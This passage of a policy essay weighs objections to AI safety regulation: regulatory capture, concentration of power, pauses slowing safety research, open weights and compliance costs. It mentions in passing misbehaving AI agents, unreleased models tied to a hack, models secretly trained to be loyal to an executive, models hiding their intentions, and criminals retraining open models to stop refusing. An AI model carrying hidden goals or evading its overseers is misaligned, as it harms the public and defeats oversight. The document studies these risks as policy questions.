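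A former congressional staffer suggested a more plausible motive to Wei and colleagues. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing new while competitors have to catch up. This could apply to Anthropic, which published its own safety policy in 2023. But if what Anthropic already does is good for the public, a law that makes other companies do the same isn't capture, whatever the motive.

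Anthropic's record on SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding California bill, also counts against the idea that it wants the costliest rules possible. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company came to support the bill only after revisions it had helped influence, and still had doubts. Amodei later said that the bill's precise tests would have gone out of date too quickly, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. But the episode also shows how much a developer can influence a law that would bind it.

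Sacks, by then out of the White House, repeated the charge in August 2026. He said a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. Models, he said, would wait in long queues for testing and approval. Amodei said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, mostly sided with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, though he conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

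Training a leading AI model costs far more than opening a restaurant. An economist among Wei's interviewees thought talk of regulatory barriers made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars, because few new companies could compete anyway. Another interviewee said that developers had no reason to build such barriers yet, since they hadn't turned AI into a commercial success. That reason no longer holds, because Anthropic now has a large market to defend. Kahn wrote that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The first premise is therefore weak for disclosure laws and stronger for licensing, where Sacks's queues could delay a small company long enough to ruin it.

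### Who knows enough to write the rules

More evidence supports the second premise. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers.

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would lose a race with China, or promote their own safety policies as the model for law |
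| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Companies fund research centres and supply the computing power that universities lack |
| Control of information | 9 | Developers withhold details of their models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and want to be close to famous executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host events |

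Donations came up as an important channel of influence at the time in only four interviews. Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door, and some expected it to matter more once there were rules to enforce. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. In the United States, a top aide to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Amodei acknowledges that every major AI company, including his own, has hired policy experts from recent administrations.

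A more recent study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), tried to count capture directly. It listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justifications in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. These are arguments for less regulation, which fits what Wei's interviewees feared. But the count measures how often journalists describe such behaviour, not how often it changes a law. The list also includes companies' violations and disputed readings of existing laws, even though a company can break a law without having captured anyone.

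Officials depend on AI companies for information even where there is no regulation. The public knows about OpenAI's 19 misbehaving agents because OpenAI chose to publish the cases. Without a legal duty to report, officials have only what companies volunteer, so this dependence is a reason to pass disclosure laws. It counts more against licensing, because an official who must decide whether a model is safe enough to release may have to rely on tests the applicant designed and data only the applicant holds.

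### Company money on both sides

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal preemption, a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

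AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to a count Stan cites. The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, over 40% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

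The money achieved little in November. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its most on any competitive race, and the candidate lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs put into competitive races was spent on the losing side. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger over data centres had helped the Democrats win Congress. Stigler assumed that the public would be too scattered to resist an organised industry. That assumption fails when people can see the issue in their own neighbourhoods, but it is more likely to hold for the technical details of a testing standard, which few voters will read.

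Election results can also understate influence. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where a donation can earn a future lawmaker's goodwill without deciding the race. Threats may also deter legislators from introducing bills, an effect that a count of wins and losses would miss. One of Wei's interviewees said that when Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views and oppose others, many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

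If large companies fight a law, that is evidence against capture in Stigler's sense, because a company that expected the law to protect it from competitors would support it. The Decoder described Anthropic as the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly and mentioned reports that OpenAI had used legal threats against the law's supporters. Those reports suggest that OpenAI didn't expect the law to benefit it.

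In the wider sense, the same opposition counts as capture if it succeeds and leaves the public worse protected. But if critics treat both support for a law and opposition to it as proof of capture, no evidence could count against the theory. They can avoid this by saying in advance what a good rule would contain, then checking whether industry pressure moved the law away from it. Accusations of capture can also serve business interests, so critics should apply the same test to them. Wei and colleagues cite Andreessen's writings among those whose sincerity is open to question, and they refer to research on Boston, where talk of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of taxis and similar services.

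### When better rules are not enough

Supporters of regulation often reply that the danger of capture is a reason to write better rules, with public reporting, independent experts and exemptions for small firms. Lawmakers can do some of this, as they did with the revenue threshold in SB 53.

The reply fails if the companies also control the design of the regulation. The exemption Anthropic proposed helped its smaller competitors, but the same access would let another company propose an exemption for itself, as Mistral tried to in Europe. Capture can also come later, when public attention has moved on and officials are deciding how to apply the law. In Tabarrok's environmental example, a strong movement won the law it wanted and then lost control of its effects. There may also be some kinds of influence that no rule can prevent. Most of Wei's interviewees doubted that transparency requirements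 would be enough to curb industry influence, and many saw no practical remedy for officials' deference to people they admire.

Even partly captured rules may be worth having if the original risk is large enough. Suppose a rule would halve *q* from 10% to 5% if it worked as intended, but capture leaves it with a fifth of that effect, and *q* falls only to 9%. If *p*, the chance that standard methods leave a dangerous system misaligned, is 20%, the weakened rule still cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1.8%. If *p* is 1%, it cuts the risk from 0.1% to 0.09%, and a technical-ease optimist can reasonably say that the rule isn't worth having.

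Capture can also make a rule worse than no rule. If a developer influences the tests behind an AI system's official approval, and a bank stops monitoring the system closely because it is approved, *q* goes up. An institutional optimist then has as much reason to oppose the rule as anyone who thinks alignment is easy.

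## The objection that safety rules concentrate power

Even a rule that industry hasn't captured could do harm by concentrating power. The small group of officials who enforce it or companies that hold its permits could gain lasting control over others through their authority over AI or privileged access to it. Technical-ease optimists have a particular reason to fear this. If AI systems reliably obey whoever controls them, they are unlikely to seize power for themselves, but a president, a general or a chief executive could use them to seize it.

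The formula *p* × *q* covers only misalignment, so this danger needs a term of its own:

**total risk ≈ p × q + c**

Here *c* is the chance that a few people use obedient AI systems to take lasting control. Suppose *p*, the chance of a misaligned system, is 1%, and *q*, the chance that society fails to contain it, is 10%. A licensing law that halves *q* removes 0.05 percentage points of risk. If the law also raises *c* from 2% to 2.1%, it adds 0.1 points, twice what it removes. If *p* were 20%, the law would remove 1 point, ten times what it adds. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the objection appeals most to people who think alignment is easy. Those people also have reason to estimate a higher *c*, because AI systems that follow orders are more useful to someone trying to seize power.

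### Why AI may favour the powerful anyway

Pope expects AI to concentrate power even if governments do nothing. In *AI is centralizing by default; let’s not make it worse*, he argues that AI systems are easy to control, but also that the richest organisations tend to build the best ones. Models become more capable when developers make them bigger, train them for longer or give them more computing power, all of which takes money. OpenAI gave up being a pure nonprofit because it needed to raise enough investment to do this.

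Until now, money could buy only a limited advantage in intelligence. A billionaire can hire clever people, but they may be hard to find, work badly together or refuse to do what they think is wrong. Pope expects AI to let governments, companies and rich individuals convert money directly into loyal intelligence. A government could have AI systems read everyone's messages and pick out people to imprison. In 2023, he thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was probably already good enough for this, and that collecting the messages was the harder part.

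Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a similar argument in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She argued that anyone who wants to launch a coup or run a company the size of Amazon needs the cooperation of thousands of people, who can refuse. If AI systems can do all the work, that check disappears. Citizens also lose the bargaining power that their labour and taxes give them, so they can be neglected, much as oil-rich autocrats can neglect people whose taxes they don't need. Hadshar said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI didn't improve beyond its level at the time of the interview.

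Pope sees one strong force against the concentration of power. Running a model costs far less than training it, so once a model has learned a skill, its developer can offer it to millions of people cheaply. He therefore thinks rules that create lasting inequalities in access to the best AI are among the most dangerous.

### Which rules concentrate power

Pope says he does not assume that government regulation always means centralization. In his example, a pause on all the leading labs lets others catch up, which makes power less concentrated, while a pause on half of them lets the other half pull further ahead.

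Suppose two leading labs score 100 on some measure of capability, a smaller lab scores 70, and each normally gains 15 points a year. If both leaders have to pause for two years, the smaller lab catches up with them at 100. If only one leader has to pause, the other reaches 130 and leads both rivals by 30 points.

Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, warns of the opposite effect, that a pause might entrench the leading labs by preventing others from catching up. He compares it to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which entrenched the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. The two predictions are about different kinds of pause. A cap on capability lets weaker labs catch up to the cap, while a ban on training any new model keeps every lab where it is. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate for which Pope wrote his essay, participants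 mostly had a cap in mind. Governments would ban models trained with more computing power than GPT-4 and allow smaller ones. But they would also stop exporting advanced chips to countries that didn't take part, which would hold those countries back.

Even under a ceiling, the leaders would keep their customers, data and computer chips. Pope tentatively guesses that slowing hardware progress would reduce centralization, because large organisations gain most from more computing power. He also thinks regulation might, on average, spread AI development more evenly across countries, since those furthest behind have the least reason to adopt strict rules. He makes an exception for China because it is authoritarian, close to the frontier and optimistic about AI.

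Pope most fears an approval panel with wide discretion. Anyone who wanted to adapt an AI system to a new purpose would have to persuade officials that the purpose was "appropriate" or wouldn't eliminate too many jobs. The panel could veto any use it disliked, so politicians would compete to control it. The panel would also have a reason never to accept that anyone had solved alignment, because its authority would depend on the problem remaining unsolved. Pope would limit such a panel to narrowly defined safety concerns, measured as objectively as possible.

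He compares the decision to one governments might have made about ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The ability to disconnect any computer might have seemed minor then, but it would be a powerful tool of censorship today.

### Howard's argument against restricted access

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made a broader case against regulating the development of models. He was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most advanced models, possibly enforced through licensing. His argument runs as follows:

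1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that it will never be used for harm.
2. A regulator that insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.
3. People with full access can retrain the model, study its internals and use it to build better ones, so their advantage over everyone else keeps growing.
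4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this imbalance becomes dangerous, and people who want power will do whatever they can to get full access.

They might steal a model through bribery or blackmail, or train their own, which Howard thought cost about $100 million. They might also seek jobs at the companies that own the models or seats on the licensing board, which he thought could become the most powerful group in the world.

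Howard concedes that if AI progress levels off, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and lead to some regulatory capture, which "we can live with". His objection applies to the case that most worries supporters of licensing, in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. He would regulate how people use AI instead. For example, anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first.

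Later incidents undermine Howard's premise that developing a model can't be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), an Axios report, attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, to unreleased models. Developers already use models in their own testing and research, and a law that applied only to products would not cover that use.

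Howard's remedy of publishing every model would also leave much of the imbalance in place, because it would spread knowledge of how models work more evenly than the power to use them. If a company and a village school have the same model but the company has a million times as many chips, the company can run a million times as many copies.

### Tyranny by whoever enforces a ban

Barnett, though an institutional optimist, made the most detailed argument that a long pause could lead to tyranny. In 2023 he gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments might pass such a ban openly or make the rules so strict that they amount to one. They might also keep extending a pause meant to be short, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a permanent phase-out.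 An AI pause would be especially hard to end if companies first had to prove their systems safe, because nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions.

A country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, so Barnett expects some countries to try. Enforcement would become harder as AI became cheaper to train. He cites estimates that the price of computing halves every two or three years and that, in computer vision, better algorithms halve the computing power needed about every nine months. If both rates held, the cost of training a given system would fall tenfold in about two years, so a ban that made chips ten times more expensive would delay that system by only about two years. Governments would eventually have to watch ordinary computers and stop researchers from publishing better algorithms, and Barnett thinks that only a global police state could keep this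 up for decades.

Belrose draws the same conclusion in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She thinks countries are unlikely to agree on a global ban, and that they would be much more tempted to cheat on one than on the existing chemical weapons ban, because advanced AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons. She also thinks the world government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of "permanent tyranny", which she counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

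This is a good argument against an indefinite worldwide ban, but it doesn't extend to most safety regulation. A one-year pause on training runs that cost a billion dollars would require inspectors at some large data centres, not surveillance of every home. Requiring a company to report accidents needs even less surveillance. Barnett himself says that many kinds of AI regulation may be desirable. He also accepts that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, so even his case against a long pause depends on his view that the evidence for such a catastrophe is weak.

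### Control and distribution

Barak describes a more general conflict between controlling AI and distributing it. Control means limiting the best models to governments or trusted organisations and keeping research secret. Distribution means giving many people access and making governments and AI companies disclose how they use AI. Fear of terrorists is a reason to favour control, but fear of dictators is a reason to favour distribution. He thinks neither extreme is likely to end well and wants restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

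The right balance between equipping defenders and blocking attackers depends on the danger. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because even a small hospital could afford an AI system that installs updates and watches its network all night. He would therefore put at least as much effort into defence as into blocking attackers there. He is less sure about biological weapons, where a model's refusal to help can give people time to build other defences, such as early detection of new viruses.

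Barak doubts that developers can justify keeping their best models to themselves on safety grounds. Companies would still use those models to train their successors, and governments would use them for national security, which he considers the riskiest applications. If a model is reliable enough for that work, he argues, its developer should be able to build safeguards good enough for the public. Much of the protection would come from monitoring, since a North Korean intelligence officer might risk a refusal from an American model but not being found out. Barak acknowledges that a model with a billion users faces different attacks from one inside a laboratory, so reliability in one setting doesn't guarantee safety in the other.

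A pause could control AI development and still distribute power. Barak was pleasantly surprised that one detailed proposal, *AI 2040 Plan A* from the AI Futures Project, included complete openness about research and broad access to AI. But he warns that very intrusive compliance checks on companies could also concentrate power.

### How concentrated the market already is

Belrose's own optimism relies partly on concentrated power. She expects well-behaved AI systems to keep rogue ones in check, and weakly expects defence to have the advantage over attack, "mainly through centralization-of-power effects". This is hard to reconcile with her fear of tyranny, because a group strong enough to suppress every rogue system might also be strong enough to suppress its political opponents.

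The two positions are compatible if the defenders are numerous and independent. Nine companies that each had 10% of the world's computing power could together overwhelm a rogue system with the remaining 10%, and none could rule the other eight. But somebody has to get them to cooperate against the rogue system and stop them from merging or conspiring. Governments normally do this through police forces and competition law, so this version of technical optimism depends on capable institutions.

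The AI market in 2026 looks little like those nine equal companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their most powerful models unreleased, and Mills reports that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future ones for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model, Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The gap between these companies and everyone else arose without a licensing board. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

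Before the government stepped in, the companies were also choosing who could use some of their most capable models. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar initiative called Daybreak. PCWPlus.hu's *A Fehér Ház döntheti el, ki használhatja a legerősebb AI-modelleket* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 has similar capabilities to the more widely available Fable 5, but lacks some of Fable 5's cybersecurity restrictions. This is close to the division Howard predicted between full and restricted access, but it happened without the law he thought would cause it.

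The American government then added a second layer of control. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that an executive order in early June set up a voluntary review that gave officials no authority to block a launch. On 12 June the government issued an export control order, and Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users. Two weeks later, South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that officials would give more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, including many of the largest companies, access to Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners.

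By July, two unnamed sources had told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The White House disputed this and called participation "voluntary" (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. In August, the White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models but didn't publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

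These events support part of the objection. Officials acting in the name of security gained influence over who could use a powerful technology, and large companies were among the first to benefit. But officials did this through existing powers and informal requests, under a nominally voluntary policy, so blocking a licensing law would not have prevented it. A law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might have reduced their discretion.

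### Limiting the people in control

If the main danger is the person controlling an AI system, the law can try to limit what that person can do with it. Pope suggests banning governments from using AI for mass censorship, providing independent oversight and appeals for AI regulation, and preventing long-lasting gaps between the AI available to the public and that available to political elites and security services. These are regulations too, so an optimist who thinks alignment is easy and follows Pope's reasoning has reason to support some rules and oppose others.

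Some safety measures would reduce both *p* and *c*. Hadshar worries that a chief executive could train models to be secretly loyal to him and then sell them to the government. Outside auditors might find hidden goals like this one, whether they arose by accident or by design. She considers such audits helpful but narrow, and warns that blocking one group's route to power may improve another's chances.

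The law can do this only if its enforcers can keep up. Barak says that existing American laws don't anticipate what AI can do for mass surveillance or automated decisions about people's lives, and that Congress and the courts have been slower to adapt to AI than the executive branch they are supposed to check. If a president ordered a tax agency staffed by AI systems to pursue his opponents, those systems would not leak, resign or expose wrongdoing. Hadshar likewise points out that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. She can imagine a country that still holds elections while a few people with control over AI choose the candidates and decide foreign policy.

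Barak doesn't want AI systems to solve this by disobeying. He considers it undemocratic for companies to build models that leak government secrets whenever the models judge it right, and a model in a classified facility may have too little information to recognise an abuse of power. He would instead give oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens strong AI systems of their own. An AI monitor could read far more documents than a human inspector, and an agency might show it secrets no person would be allowed to see, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards.

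However, the government would have to allow this scrutiny of itself, and under arrangements like those of 2026 it could also influence whether the people scrutinizing it got the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor, who trust institutions more than most, also warn about growing state powers. Someone who fears that officials will abuse their authority over AI needs courts and legislatures that are independent enough to overrule those officials and quick enough to do it in time.

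## The objection that restrictions slow safety work and open research

Belrose fears that a pause on AI development would lead to tyranny, and she also thinks it would make AI systems less safe. If researchers learn to control AI mainly by working with the best models available, a law that keeps them from using those models raises *p*, the chance that standard methods leave a dangerous system misaligned. Other critics make similar objections to licensing, audits and any rule that makes it risky to publish a model.

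### Belrose's case against a pause

Her argument has five steps:

1. Safety research depends on feedback. Researchers test a model, see what goes wrong, correct it and test again.
2. A pause would confine them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which they could already align fairly well.
3. Chips would keep improving, because they have many uses besides AI and most pause proposals leave them alone.
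4. When the pause ended, developers would suddenly have much more computing power to train with, and capability would jump.
5. Sudden jumps are the kind of progress she fears most, because they leave little time for correction.

Belrose cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence that feedback matters. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She thinks this work did little good at best and spread misleading ideas that still confuse the field. *Pause For Thought* records Daniel Filan's objection that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Belrose criticizes, got some things right and described something like the direction of modern alignment research.

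How much feedback researchers would lose during a pause depends on when it starts. Some participants in the 2023 debate preferred a "surgical" pause, which would begin just before AI became dangerous, when researchers had advanced models to experiment on, but it is hard to know when that moment has come. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would pause much later than GPT-4. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it would let development continue until the mid-2030s and stop at AI that outperforms top human experts. Researchers would then have excellent models to study, but those models would be far more dangerous if something went wrong.

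Feedback from current models may also be less informative than Belrose assumes. One of Reed's interviewees argues that researchers also need theory, because experiments on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence with weaker systems. Marks similarly worries that some dangerous tendencies appear only once a model is clever enough to benefit from them. A pause would harm theoretical work much less than experiments.

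### What happens to computing power during a pause

Belrose estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021:

**growth in computing power per dollar = 2^(years ÷ 2.5)**

Over ten years that is four doublings, or a 16-fold increase, and over twenty years it is eight doublings, or a 256-fold increase. But the 2023 open letter that started the debate asked for a pause of only six months, and the increase over that period, at the same rate, is about 15%. Cheaper chips are therefore a serious problem for a ten-year pause but only a small one for a six-month pause.

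However, developers also buy more chips every year. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to figures cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). If that rate continued during a pause, developers would have four times as much computing power after a year. The rate might not continue, since investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres if nobody were allowed to use them to train better models.

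AI developers have no such reserve today. Leicht says in *Press Play To Continue* that new methods have always needed about as much computing power as was available, so progress has been limited by how fast companies can build. He considers this one of the luckiest features of the current situation, and a long pause could end it. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks humanity isn't ready to build superintelligence, but in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* he also worries that a moratorium could let computing power accumulate and leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts.

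Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled what happens when developers catch up after a pause. His scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. Without regulation, AI surpasses top human experts 18 months later, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing, so that he can isolate the effect of accumulated computing power.

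A 12-month pause at the start then means the world spends an extra year with the early models, which adds a little risk. Afterwards developers have more computing power and pass through the later stages faster, so the world spends less time with each of the more dangerous models. This reduces the risk about seven times as much as the extra year increases it, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. If the pause starts after the first 12.8 months, the models already in use are dangerous enough that it does more harm than good.

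Gan's result depends on the assumption that going through a set of new capabilities twice as fast doubles the danger per month but halves the number of months, so the total danger stays the same. Belrose would reject this assumption because she thinks faster progress increases the total danger. Gan acknowledges that if she is right, catching up quickly could increase the risk.

### Evasion, relocation and misdirected effort

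Belrose also expects people to get around a pause. Illegal laboratories could rent computers in countries that hadn't joined, and the least cautious researchers could take jobs there. Legal companies could exploit the definition of a banned model, for instance by building models that have fewer parameters but use them more efficiently. Safety researchers might need government approval because their work could also make models more capable. She compares the likely delays to those the Food and Drug Administration causes in medical research.

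Growing computing power would make cheating easier. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to match the original pace of research. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), argues that the longer a treaty's pause lasts, the faster secret advances come and the less time other countries have to respond.

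Leicht was responding to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop data centre construction. The ban would slow the build-up of computing power that Belrose fears, at least in the United States. But Leicht expects the chips, money and talent to move abroad, beyond the reach of American voters. He thinks Congress would be tempted to pass the popular domestic ban before an election and leave the difficult treaty for later. A single country that refused to sign the treaty could become the new centre of AI development.

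The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn applies the objection to regulation more broadly in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of four short stories:

- A safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous capabilities. Her manager orders her to work instead on its slightly worse recognition of faces with tattoos or piercings, because the regulator won't approve it otherwise.
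- A small group asks for computing power to run a harmless experiment on how models work. The regulator refuses, while approving huge requests from large AI companies and defence contractors whose applications fit its forms.
- After a frightening film, the United States bans most AI research. Within one to four years other countries have caught up, with less concern for safety, and the safety research done on weak American systems in the meantime proves useless.
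- A law forbids anyone to train large models without a licence, which wipes out useful open models. Everyone has to buy AI from a few companies, which come to dominate the economy.

1a3orn presents the stories as illustrations, not predictions, but expects more than one of these patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. The stories describe very different laws, as do Belrose's warnings. The table shows which measures could cause each problem.

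| Feared effect | Pause | Licensing | Audits and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers lack stronger models to study | Yes | Only where officials refuse or delay permits | No |
| Computing power accumulates, then capability jumps | Yes, if the supply of chips keeps growing | Only if many permits stall and then arrive together | No |
| Developers hide or move abroad | Yes | Yes, if permits are hard to get | Little reason to |
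| Safety staff spend their time on compliance | A little | Yes | Yes, if the requirements are badly chosen |
| Useful open models disappear | Yes, above the limit | Yes, if a licence requires restricted access | Only if the rules assume that developers control every copy |

Belrose's main argument, about feedback and a sudden jump, is therefore no reason to oppose a duty to report accidents. Leicht himself supports transparency, safety reporting, whistleblower protection and independent assessment. The face recognition story is a better objection to audits, because an outdated checklist can waste time even when development continues.

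Lawmakers can keep a mandatory test from turning into a pause by setting a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal under which CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. This would prevent long queues, but the institute warns that the requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools. It adds that officials can be slow to define basic terms. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of a reportable one.

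### Open weights and the fight over SB 1047

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outside researchers get the white-box access on which Belrose bases her optimism. They can read the model's internal activity, retrain it and repeat experiments on an exact copy. Customers of a restricted service can usually only send prompts and read the answers. For example, nobody outside the company could use such a service to build a lie detector like Cundy and Gleave's. Open weights also let people run a model on their own machines and adapt it to specialised tasks.

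If every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power needs a licence, and the licence requires the developer to control who uses the model, nobody can publish a model above that threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more developers as chips improve. At Belrose's rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in ten years, which a university might be able to afford. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that such thresholds can cover harmless systems and miss smaller, riskier ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

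A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer monitor users, refuse requests or withdraw the model. If it is also liable for harm that strangers do with modified copies, its safest choice is not to publish.

Both concerns came up in the fight over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to ZwillGen, the bill would have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, with penalties based on the cost of the computing power. A company can't shut down copies of its model that other people have downloaded. The bill's final text limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but developers of open models still worried about liability for copies they didn't control.

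California's later law, SB 53, includes none of those requirements. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes it as replacing engineering mandates with disclosure and accountability. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Neither that threshold nor the law's revenue threshold depends on whether a developer publishes a model's weights, so a company can release an open model as long as it makes the required disclosures.

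The EU's AI Act is stricter, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

The case for open weights is weakest on misuse. Open weights make a model easy to study, but they also let criminals easily retrain it to stop refusing requests. Even if models are easy to control, that doesn't prevent misuse, because criminals can control them too. Limits on release may help for only months before another developer publishes something similar, but even months could be valuable if they give hospitals time to fix their software.

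Whether publishing a model's weights does more good than harm depends on what the model can do. Publishing a small model helps researchers a lot and criminals only a little. If a model could guide someone through making a biological weapon, the harm done by one user could outweigh the benefit of all the research it makes possible. The developer could instead give selected researchers full access without publishing the weights, but it could then exclude its critics.

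### What compliance costs

Regulation also takes up money and staff time that companies could spend on research. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of laws like SB 53, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous capabilities and report what they find.

Alexander based his estimate on METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do such testing, whose budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company might spend $25 million on the same work. Training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of about 1%. He guessed that later requirements for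 outside audits and tracking the location of chips might add another 1%.

The writer Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that no company can keep compliance work separate from everything else it does. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but he thinks the department strains the business far out of proportion to its size. He also expects requirements to put off talented young researchers and to grow over time, as financial regulation did after 2008.

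Alexander's 1% already includes an allowance for delay, so the disagreement is about how delays add up. If computing power doubles every six months, a company that loses 2% of it makes up the loss in about five days. But if a review holds up each of ten successive experiments by a week, the company loses ten weeks, even if the reviews cost little. A test before release is therefore likely to cause little delay, while requiring approval at every stage of research could cause a great deal. Krishnan himself accepts some rules, including whistleblower protection and adversarial testing before release.

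Neither writer had measured costs to work from, and the available figures are still mostly estimates for other kinds of law:

- *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system under the EU's AI Act.
- Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill*, puts the cost of AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. He got these figures by asking four language models.
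- *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Language models playing the part of compliance officers predicted much higher costs than official forecasts did.

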